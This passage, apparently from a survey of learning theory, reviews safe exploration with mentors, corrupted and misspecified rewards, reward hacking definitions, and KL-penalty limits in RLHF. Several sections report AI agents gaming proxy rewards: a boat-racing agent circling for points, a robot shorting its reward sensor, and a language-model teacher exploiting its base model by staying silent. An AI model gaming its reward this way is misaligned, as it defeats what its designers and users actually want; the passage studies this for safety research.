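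The rate is so slow because the agent has to gather examples throughout the space, and the number of regions of a given size grows exponentially with the dimension. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it would not have to cover the whole space by asking. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that it needs a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. By the bound they cite, the list for 100 million steps could have about 4 billion entries when the VC dimension is 1, and about $10^{96}$ when it is 10.

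### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning obtains a stronger result from stronger assumptions. The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the rewards. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that in every state it avoids actions that would destroy long-run value and takes one of the best long-run actions with probability above a fixed minimum.

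Because a sane advisor never enters a trap, the agent can use the advisor's behaviour as a test of safety. The agent picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

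Suppose one of two actions, A and B, is safe and the other leads to a trap, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Under one hypothesis the advisor always takes A, and under the other it always takes B. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates. If the advisor takes A, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can take A by itself from then on. Delegating once is enough to solve this problem, whereas every algorithm without help has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds. The check also prevents the failure of plain Thompson sampling in Heaven or Hell.

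The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, because very unlikely hypotheses could otherwise keep blocking useful actions. It might discard the true hypothesis, and this risk adds a term of order $\eta N$ to the regret bound.

Kosoy proved that the average regret per step is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For an agent that looks about 100 million steps ahead ($1-\gamma=10^{-8}$), this gives 1% regret and 100 delegations, ignoring constants. But the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who picks a best action at least 10% of the time, they raise the regret bound from 1% to more than 70%, which is barely informative.

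Unlike the agent in *Safe Learning*, Kosoy's agent can end up performing much better than its advisor. For example, no action in a bandit problem is a trap, so even an advisor who chooses at random is sane, and the agent will still learn to use the best arm.

### Pessimism about unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to finite MDPs. The agent considers a countable list of world models. Each model may depend on the whole history, and the list can include every world whose probabilities a computer could approximate. The true world must be on this list, and the mentor's policy must be on a similar list of policies.

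The pessimistic agent ranks the world models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a level $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. Since such an agent would rarely try anything new, it also estimates how well the mentor might do by sampling one world model and one mentor model from its beliefs. It asks the mentor to act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

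Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before and that a computer can recognize within given limits on time and memory. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of a certain altered world divided by that of the true one. The altered world is identical to the true world until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. As long as $E$ has not happened, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the altered world therefore stays among those the agent considers, and in that world an action that causes $E$ has a value of zero.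 The agent takes some other action, or asks the mentor if every action looks equally bad.

This reverses the argument about the eighth button press, where the possibility of a strange world with eternal reward forced an asymptotically optimal agent to try everything. Now the possibility of an equally strange world with no further reward stops the agent from doing anything unprecedented. The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it in advance.

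The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the true world has a prior probability of 1% and the altered world is a thousand times less probable, the guarantee with $\beta=0.95$ is uninformative. To limit the chance of causing $E$ to 1%, the designer would need $1-\beta=10^{-7}$. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start helps, because the evidence raises the probability of the true world. The agent also treats beneficial events the same as harmful ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid being the first to cure a disease, unless the mentor took the decisive action.

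A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run. But the results give no finite bounds on regret or on the number of questions, and the calculation is intractable unless the list of models is very simple. The performance guarantee also compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current position, so only the separate result about unprecedented events protects against traps.

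### Asking for rollouts

A helper can provide information instead of recommending actions. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019), the learner can request rollouts, which are sample runs that show what may follow from its present state, rather than enter a dangerous region itself. As Plaut and colleagues describe the result, it applies to a finite number of states, and the regret bound grows in proportion to that number. The bound also depends on a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to $T$.

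The four approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Mentor | Prior knowledge | States | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in unfamiliar states | Demonstrates a fixed policy, not necessarily the best | A learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's; distances between states | Can be infinite | Nearly the mentor's total reward, with a sublinear number of questions |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes a best action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth; the rewards | Finite | Nearly the best possible reward, with few delegations |
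| Bayesian pessimism | Follows any policy on a countable list | A countable list of worlds that includes the true one | Any history | The mentor's level in the limit; probably no unprecedented events |
| Rollouts on request | Supplies sample runs | No prior over possible worlds | Finite | Regret that depends on how bad irreversible actions are |

### How safe is the mentor?

Low regret doesn't make an agent safe if its mentor is reckless. If the mentor's chance of survival goes to zero as $T$ grows, an agent that crashes immediately has subconstant regret under the first definition, because both products are close to zero. Plaut and colleagues accept this. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

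This requirement is strict because the mentor has to be safe over the agent's whole working life. A driver who makes a fatal error once in a million decisions has a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 decisions, but only about an $e^{-100}$ chance of surviving the 100 million steps of the earlier example. A longer run reduces the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help, but it also makes an imperfect mentor more likely to make a fatal error.

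*Safe Learning* partly avoids this problem by comparing the logarithms of the two products, so the agent's chance of survival must be proportionally close to the mentor's. If the mentor's chance is $e^{-100}$, an agent whose chance is $e^{-101}$ has a regret of 1. A second version sums the differences in risk at each step to measure the total irreversible damage the agent adds. Both versions remain meaningful when the mentor is imperfect, but neither makes the agent safer than the mentor.

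All these methods need a mentor who behaves safely when asked, which is easier than supervising an agent and stepping in when it is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, even though the same person would never take those actions by accident. But the mentor must still respond in time. An agent can ask a surgeon for help before an operation, but a backup driver may have only a second or two to understand a situation that the car's software has just flagged as unfamiliar.

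### Can the agent recognize the unfamiliar?

The test in *Safe Learning* assumes that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem in machine learning. They argue that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest matching example, which should be easier to obtain than a full description of how states resemble each other. They propose a model with imperfect detection as future work.

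A false alarm from the detector takes some of the mentor's time, but a missed warning removes the limit on how much harm an error can do. Suppose the agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations and the detector misses one in a thousand, or ten in total. If each miss independently had a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the agent would have only a 35% chance of avoiding one. More steps would not help unless the detector also improved.

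Similarity can also be misleading. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, local generalization would fail for an agent that represented size as a single number. They answer that a better representation would put the two spots far apart. The theorem requires only that *some* suitable representation exist, not that the agent know it explicitly.

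This answer moves the difficulty to the detector. A suitable representation may well exist for almost any task, since one could place states far apart whenever their risks differ. But the agent has to measure distances in that representation, and a detector trained on ordinary images might represent the two spots as nearly identical. A representation that captures more of the relevant distinctions may also need more dimensions. In the earlier calculation, going from one dimension to ten raises the share of steps on which the agent asks a question from 1% to 43%.

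A Bayesian agent relies on its prior instead of a distance measure, but the prior must then include the true world or something close to it. Plaut and colleagues left out Bayesian methods because they require a lot of computation, but think it is too early to abandon them.

They are also interested in agents that learn caution without a mentor. A person who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards, and an agent could similarly learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe. Their current model cannot represent this because the agent learns nothing from its own results.

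## When the reward itself is wrong

The agent in *Safe Learning* copies its mentor and ignores rewards, so a faulty reward signal cannot mislead it. Most of the other learners in earlier sections maximize whatever reward they receive, and their guarantees depend on that reward being correct. Theorists use "misspecification" for several ways the reward can be wrong. The learner's model of the reward may be too simple to fit the facts. An adversary may have altered some of the rewards the learner sees. Or the designers may have given the agent a proxy reward, which differs from the true reward, the one they want maximized. Regret bounds can account for a poor model and a limited amount of tampering, but they do not protect against a bad proxy.

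### A model that is too simple

When there are many arms, a learner can save time by assuming that each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Kazerouni and colleagues did for web pages. It can then predict the reward of an arm it has never played. Suppose that even the best such formula is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ for some arms. With $d$ features and $n$ rounds, *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) gives a regret bound of order

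$$\sqrt{dn}+\varepsilon n\sqrt d,$$

up to logarithmic factors. With four features, an error of 0.01 and a million rounds, the first term is 2,000 and the second is 20,000. The bound on the average regret per round therefore levels off at about 0.02 instead of going to zero. According to the review in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), a term that grows in proportion to $\varepsilon n$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

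A single arm that departs from the linear formula can do even more damage. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any algorithm with the optimal regret on truly linear problems has regret proportional to $n$ on some problem with one such arm. The proof uses about $\sqrt n$ arms. To keep its regret near $\sqrt n$, the learner can play the inferior arms only about $\sqrt n$ times in total, so it hardly ever plays some of them. If one of these is in fact the best, the learner will probably never find out.

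A learner whose linear reward formula is wrong can stop using it. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds that the features stop being useful once the formula's error is large compared with $\Delta/\sqrt d$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in average reward between the best arm and the next, and $d$ is the number of features. If there are enough rounds to try every arm, the learner may as well then use an ordinary bandit algorithm that treats each arm separately. This works because regret is computed from each arm's true average reward and the learner observes unbiased samples of that average, so more data can correct its mistake.

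### Rewards that an adversary has altered

In click fraud, a network of bots makes searches that bring up a certain advertisement and never clicks on it, so that it looks unpopular and a competitor's advertisement replaces it. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, model this as a bandit problem in which an adversary may change the rewards within a budget $C$. If $r_S^t(a)$ is the original reward of arm $a$ in round $t$ and $r^t(a)$ is the altered one, then

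$$\sum_t\max_a\bigl|r^t(a)-r_S^t(a)\bigr|\le C.$$

An adversary who corrupts the rewards in only about $\log T$ of the first rounds can defeat UCB, or a similar method that drops an arm for good once its confidence interval lies below another's. Both rely heavily on a few early results, so the adversary can make the learner drop the best arm and never collect the evidence that would restore it.

The remedy of Lykouris and colleagues is to run several copies of the elimination method side by side and choose among them at random in each round. The fast copies get most of the rounds and settle on an arm quickly. The slow copies get few rounds, and therefore little of the corruption. If the adversary has a budget of 1,000, a copy that the learner uses in one round out of a thousand can expect to meet only about one unit of it. When a slow copy eliminates an arm, the faster copies must drop it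 too. The learner does not need to know $C$. Its expected regret against any fixed arm is at most of order

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{KC+\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT)$$

for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. For the two web pages with a gap of 0.1 and 100 fake results, this is about 36,000 clicks over ten million visitors, out of a possible loss of a million, if we ignore the constant. Over 10,000 visitors the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data must lose an amount that grows in proportion to $C$ on some corrupted problems. Later researchers extended the model to many other bandit problems, including *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), in which a user looks through a ranked list.

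These bounds apply to regret on the altered rewards. Regret on the original rewards differs from this by at most $2C$, because the adversary can change the total reward of the learner, or of any single arm, by at most $C$.

### Low proxy regret and high true regret

Suppose the agent has two actions. The intended one has a reward of 0.8 under both the true reward function and the proxy. The other exploits a loophole, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that always uses the loophole has zero regret on the proxy, because no action has a higher proxy reward, but its true regret is 0.8 per step.

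A good algorithm makes this outcome more certain. The gap between the two proxy rewards is 0.2, so by the earlier argument UCB1 takes the honest action at most about 2,760 times in a million steps. It uses the loophole in the remaining steps and loses about 798,000 in true reward. An agent choosing at random would lose only about 400,000. The UCB1 theorem still holds, but here it guarantees that the agent finds the loophole quickly and keeps using it.

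The robust algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues would not help either. The proxy misstates the loophole's reward by 1 in every round, whether or not the agent uses the loophole, so the budget $C$ equals the number of rounds and the bound is uninformative. A separate limit on cost would rule out the loophole only if the cost signal reflected the harm, and that signal may also be wrong.

If the proxy were within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every action, the true regret could exceed the proxy regret by at most $2\varepsilon$ per step, so a bound on proxy regret would also bound the true regret, up to that difference. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* but did not adopt it, because it fails in all their examples. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a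 lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. In another, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The errors in such cases are large and occur where the proxy is highest.

### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are false

An agent that knew its rewards might be false could try to allow for this. Everitt and colleagues studied how far it could succeed. In their corrupt reward MDP, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees

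$$\hat R(s)=C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ changes the reward in some states and leaves it alone in others. Regret counts only the true reward.

If any true reward and any corruption are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half of the largest possible regret. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each world with a mirror world, where the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value and the corruption makes the agent observe the same rewards as in the original. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. Its two regrets then add up to the difference in total true reward between the best and the worst policy, so at least one of them is half of that difference or more. In the robot example, the robot has as much reason to suspect its sensor when it bakes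 cakes as when it is in the shower.

In Heaven or Hell, the agent gets its evidence too late, but in a corrupt reward MDP with no restrictions it never gets any, even if every error is reversible and it can explore forever.

The result is unsurprising when the observed reward can be unrelated to the true one. Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem much easier by assuming that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They compared an agent that maximizes the observed reward with a Bayesian agent that uses it only as evidence about the true reward, which it maximizes in expectation. In some environments that meet these assumptions, both agents have an average regret of $1-1/N$ per step, where $N$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, this is 0.99, close to the worst possible.

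The Bayesian agent fails because no observation can change its preference once it has visited every state. Its prior makes it prefer one state, but another world fits the same observations equally well. In that world, the preferred state has the lowest true reward, and some state with a low observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen.

### Information from somewhere else

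In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if the state inflates its own reward, the agent has no other source to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

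Suppose the robot reads a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that at most one of the two rooms distorts its readings. Then either both readings are right, or the true reward is 0 in both rooms, or it is 1 in both. Now suppose the robot can ask about either room from either room, and always hears that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. If either answer were wrong, both rooms would have to be distorting what it hears, so the robot can be sure that the answers are right.

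In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than $2q$ different states. For example, if at most three states are corrupt ($q = 3$), seven observations are enough because at least four are correct and the agent can take the majority value. Everitt and colleagues proved that the Bayesian agent has sublinear true regret under these conditions. Their proof combines a first phase that discovers the true rewards with a second that runs UCRL2 on them.

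Both phases require a communicating MDP. In the first, the agent explores at random until it has received information about every state from every state. With 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 5, the bound on this phase is about $2\times10^{17}$ steps. The theorem shows that the information is sufficient, but random exploration is not a practical way to collect it and would be fatal in a world with traps.

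The argument also requires that corruption depend on where the agent is, not on which state it asks about. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but not for a supervisor who believes that standing in the shower is useful. That supervisor will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent is when it asks, so a majority vote won't correct the error, even with a thousand answers.

An agent with no second source can still avoid pursuing the highest reading by quantilizing, which means picking at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.968, about 32 states qualify. At most one of them is corrupt, so the agent has about a 97% chance of picking an uncorrupted state and earning at least 0.968. Everitt and colleagues' bound on its average regret is about 0.06,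 compared with nearly 1 for an agent that always picks the highest reading. The method depends on uncorrupted high-reward states far outnumbering corrupt ones. If the agent can choose only between the honest action and the loophole, picking at random still loses 0.4 per step.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Instead of asking an agent to cope with a bad proxy, designers could look for a proxy that is safe to maximize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total of two reward functions under policy $\pi$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

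$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans some of the three rooms in a house, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true value. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than another.

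This safety disappears if the robot can randomize. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom one day in ten. Its true reward averages 1.1 and its proxy reward 0.1. Switching to the attic alone raises the proxy to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a policy may give each action any probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward, and so carries the same information, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A constant proxy carries no information about the true reward.

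The reason is that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the weights set by the reward function. Two reward functions that are not equivalent must differ on whether some exchange is an improvement, such as spending a little less time in one state and a little more in another. Any policy that gives every action some probability can be adjusted slightly to make such an exchange in either direction. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not help, because they can be adjusted in the same way. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

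Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts any disagreement, however small and however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. It is also symmetric, so a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. An agent trained to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy by accident. In the house with the omitted kitchen, an agent that maximizes the proxy still cleans two of the three rooms.

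*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore sets a lower standard. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and defines reward hacking as occurring only if maximizing the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The dishwashing robot meets this standard, but an agent that abandons the honest action for the loophole does not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under this weaker definition, a proxy repaired with its method is no longer hackable.

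### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

Designers often learn the proxy from data because they cannot write it down. They collect examples, train a reward model to predict how people would judge them, and then train a policy to maximize the model's output. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies when it is safe to maximize a reward model that does well on new examples from the same source.

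They call a data distribution safe, for a given error $\varepsilon$ and regret $L$, if every reward model whose average error on the data is at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with true regret below $L$. They scale regret so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has a low error but the best policy under that model has a high regret.

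Suppose the loophole makes up 0.1% of the training data. A reward model that is right about the other 99.9%, but gives the loophole 1 instead of 0, has an average error of 0.001. It would easily pass a test that allowed an error of 1%. But the policy that maximizes this model's reward uses the loophole every time, which makes it the worst possible policy in the example. The loophole's frequency rises from 0.1% during the test to 100% after training. A test on 1,000 examples would also have a 37% chance of containing no instance of the loophole.

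Under the first theorem, any data distribution that gives every action positive probability is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$. In this example, the policy prefers the loophole only if the model values it at more than 0.8, so an average error below 0.0008 would exclude the mistake. But the required accuracy depends on the rarest action in the data. If the loophole appeared once in a million examples, the average error would have to be below 0.0000008. Fluri and colleagues, in their summary of the paper, call such accuracy infeasible in most realistic settings.

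For any fixed $\varepsilon$, however, a data distribution is unsafe whenever some high-regret policy takes actions that are rare enough in the data, since overrating those actions adds little to a model's average error. Collecting data more carefully may not help. Suppose a chatbot could give a harmful answer in 1,000 distinct styles, such as different languages or, in one example from the summary, with a cat emoji in place of every space. The styles' shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one style makes up at most 0.1%. With enough separate ways to behave badly, *no* data distribution is safe for the chosen $\varepsilon$.

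Fluri and colleagues also found exact conditions for safety when the policy simply maximizes the reward model. A distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. But writing down these inequalities requires knowing the true reward, which would make a reward model unnecessary.

These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model that fits the data makes a distribution unsafe, even if no ordinary training method would produce that model. Fluri and colleagues expect learned models to do better than the worst case and regard their theorems as weak evidence about current methods. Still, the theorems show that low test error alone cannot guarantee safety, so any guarantee must also depend on something else, such as how the model treats unfamiliar cases.

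### What a penalty for change can do

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots, developers don't let the policy maximize the reward model freely. They start from a base policy $\pi_0$ and subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the base policy. The best policy then has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines:

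$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base policy as a prior and the score as evidence that updates it.

We can apply this formula to the loophole. Suppose the base policy uses the loophole 0.1% of the time and otherwise takes the honest action, and the reward model gives the loophole a reward of 1 and the honest action 0.8.

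| Weight of the penalty ($\beta$) | How often the new policy uses the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0.03 |

A strong penalty works well here because the reward model overrates the loophole only moderately. But the score enters the formula through an exponential, so the loophole makes up more than half of all answers once its score exceeds the honest one by $\beta\log 999$, or about $6.9\beta$. At $\beta=1$, ten times the strongest penalty in the table, a score of 7.7 is enough. Since the loophole makes up only 0.1% of the data, this mistake adds less than 0.01 to the average error. If the loophole were a thousand times rarer, the score would have to be 14.6, and the mistake would add only about 0.000015. The rarest loopholes are the easiest to miss because the penalty for using a rare answer grows only with the logarithm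 of its rarity, while its weight in the test shrinks in proportion to its frequency.

Fluri and colleagues proved that both of their main conclusions still hold under regularization, the general name for such penalties. A small enough error still makes a distribution safe under some conditions, and sufficiently rare bad behaviour still makes it unsafe. They also proved a version for RLHF, where the data are comparisons between answers from the base policy. If every question has some bad answer that the base policy gives rarely enough, a reward model can predict nearly all the comparisons correctly and still lead to a policy with high regret. They expect this condition to hold for language models, which assign almost all their probability to a tiny fraction of possible answers.

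### Staying close to a prediction of what people would do

A KL penalty or limit that keeps a policy at a finite divergence from the base policy ensures that it never takes an action the base policy never takes. This would be valuable if the base policy were a trusted person, but in a language model the base policy only predicts what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference can remove most of the protection.

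An agent can match an accurate prediction of people's behaviour and still be far from the behaviour itself. Suppose people never press a certain button, but a predictor trained on limited data gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The predictor is very accurate, since people's behaviour diverges from it by only 0.01. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time matches the predictor exactly, but its divergence from people's behaviour is infinite because it sometimes presses a button they never press.

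Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that assigns some weight to every computable pattern of behaviour, and more to patterns with shorter descriptions. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, such as the first message on some new topic. Every pattern has a variant that is identical until $E$ happens and from then on maximizes the agent's reward. No past evidence can distinguish the two. If describing the change takes 20 extra bits, the variant has at least about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for $E$ and then adopt a nearly optimal policy while keeping its total KL divergence from the predictor to at most 13.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms). This limit stays the same however long the agent follows that policy.

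A similar construction made Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent cautious, but in this theorem the predictor does not rule out actions that no person has ever taken, so the agent can take one. This is harmful if, as Cohen and colleagues assume, the reward is wrong in a way that makes nearly maximal reward mean bad behaviour.

More training data hardly helps. The bound depends on the complexity of the simplest event that has not happened yet, and this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure of the difference between two policies, would be worse. Even if the base policy perfectly copied a trusted person, the only actions that became more likely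 would be those that maximize the faulty reward.

The theorem describes an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so they also ran an experiment. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base policy. A smaller model scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and this score was the reward. Each episode had 256 tokens (pieces of text), and the agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for its total divergence from Mixtral.

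With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more turns. The agent used many of its nats on the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used few more. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. Ten nats are enough for an agent to always do something that the base policy does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a polite student with silence. The agent exploited the predictor's overestimate of how often people behave this way.

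Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and preferred Mixtral's original teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, which suggests that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour that the predictor did not readily rule out, as the theory requires. But its simplicity does not come from maximizing reward, and the theorem is alarming because of that link. The resulting teacher was unhelpful but not dangerous. The evidence also comes from only seven training runs with one base model, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of those runs because the agent had learned too little.

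Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy in which the agent again asks for help. A pessimistic predictor gives each action the *lowest* probability that any pattern it considers plausible gives that action, instead of averaging over the patterns. If three plausible patterns give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0, the predictor gives it 0, and no finite limit on divergence from the predictor allows the agent to take it. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person to act. If the person's true policy is among the plausible patterns, a limit on divergence from this predictor is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. The chance of asking goes to zero over time. But the calculation is intractable, and they had no way to test the remedy. They also acknowledge that an agent confined to what people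 might do may lose some superhuman performance.

### Safe exploration with human judges

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to keep a policy safe throughout training when human judgments are the only signal. They treat the problem as a constrained MDP, with helpfulness as the reward and minimum levels of harmlessness as the constraints. Their algorithm doesn't train a reward model, so it avoids the errors that Fluri and colleagues describe. It slightly varies the current policy, collects human judgments of which results are better, and moves the policy in the preferred direction. A term in the objective pushes the policy back more strongly as it approaches a safety limit, and the algorithm keeps each step too small to cross the limit. With high probability, every policy it runs stays within the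 limits, including the variations it uses only to collect judgments.

The guarantee needs an initial policy that is safe by a known margin, as in earlier work on zero violation. It also makes a strong assumption about the judges. Each answer is a single yes or no, and the probability of a yes depends on the true quantity through a known, increasing function $\sigma$. When a judge decides whether a conversation is harmless enough,

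$$\mathbb P(\text{yes})=\sigma(\text{true harmlessness}-\text{required level}).$$

A common choice is $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The algorithm asks many judges and applies the inverse of $\sigma$ to the fraction who say yes. If 73% say yes, it infers a margin of about 1. Judges may therefore be very noisy, but the probability that they say yes must be exactly $\sigma$ of the true margin.

In the experiment with a language model, none of the new algorithm's policies had a negative estimated margin, compared with 44% of the policies from a primal-dual method. Helpfulness started at 2.39 and rose to 2.74 with the new algorithm and 2.94 with the primal-dual method. Chen and colleagues adjusted only eight parameters of the model. They simulated the judges using scores from two existing models and the formula that the theory assumes, so the experiment could not show what happens when real judges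 depart from that formula.

Suppose a conversation falls 0.5 short of the required level, so that the formula predicts 38% of judges will approve it. If many judges overlook a harm in the conversation and 62% approve, the algorithm estimates that it is safe by a margin of 0.5. Asking more judges would narrow the confidence interval around this wrong value.

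## Why these questions stayed marginal

To avoid traps or cope with a wrong reward, an agent needs something the standard theory does not provide, such as a mentor, a known safe policy or a second source of information about the reward. Theorists have almost certainly known that learning does harm, since Thompson had patients in mind in 1933. Yet few have worked on catastrophe or faulty rewards. Possible reasons include the mathematics of the problem and the uses that made the theory popular.

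### How small the literature is

When Wu and colleagues introduced conservative bandits in 2016, they looked for earlier work on safe exploration and reported that researchers considered the subject important, but that "no previous approach addresses the problem from a theoretical angle". This is too strong if taken literally. Moldovan and Abbeel had proved in 2012 that deciding whether a safe exploration policy exists is NP-hard, and a convergence theory from 1998 covered a learner that prepares for the worst outcome. But neither result bounds what an agent loses while it learns, and the statement is much closer to the truth if it refers only to such bounds.

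Wu and colleagues were summarizing a survey from the year before, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015). García and Fernández wrote that the field lacked an established taxonomy and proposed one that separates methods that change what the agent maximizes from methods that change how it explores. Most methods that change the objective aim for a safe policy at the end of training, and the agent often enters dangerous states repeatedly before it learns to avoid them. The survey's overview has only four papers under the heading of constrained problems.

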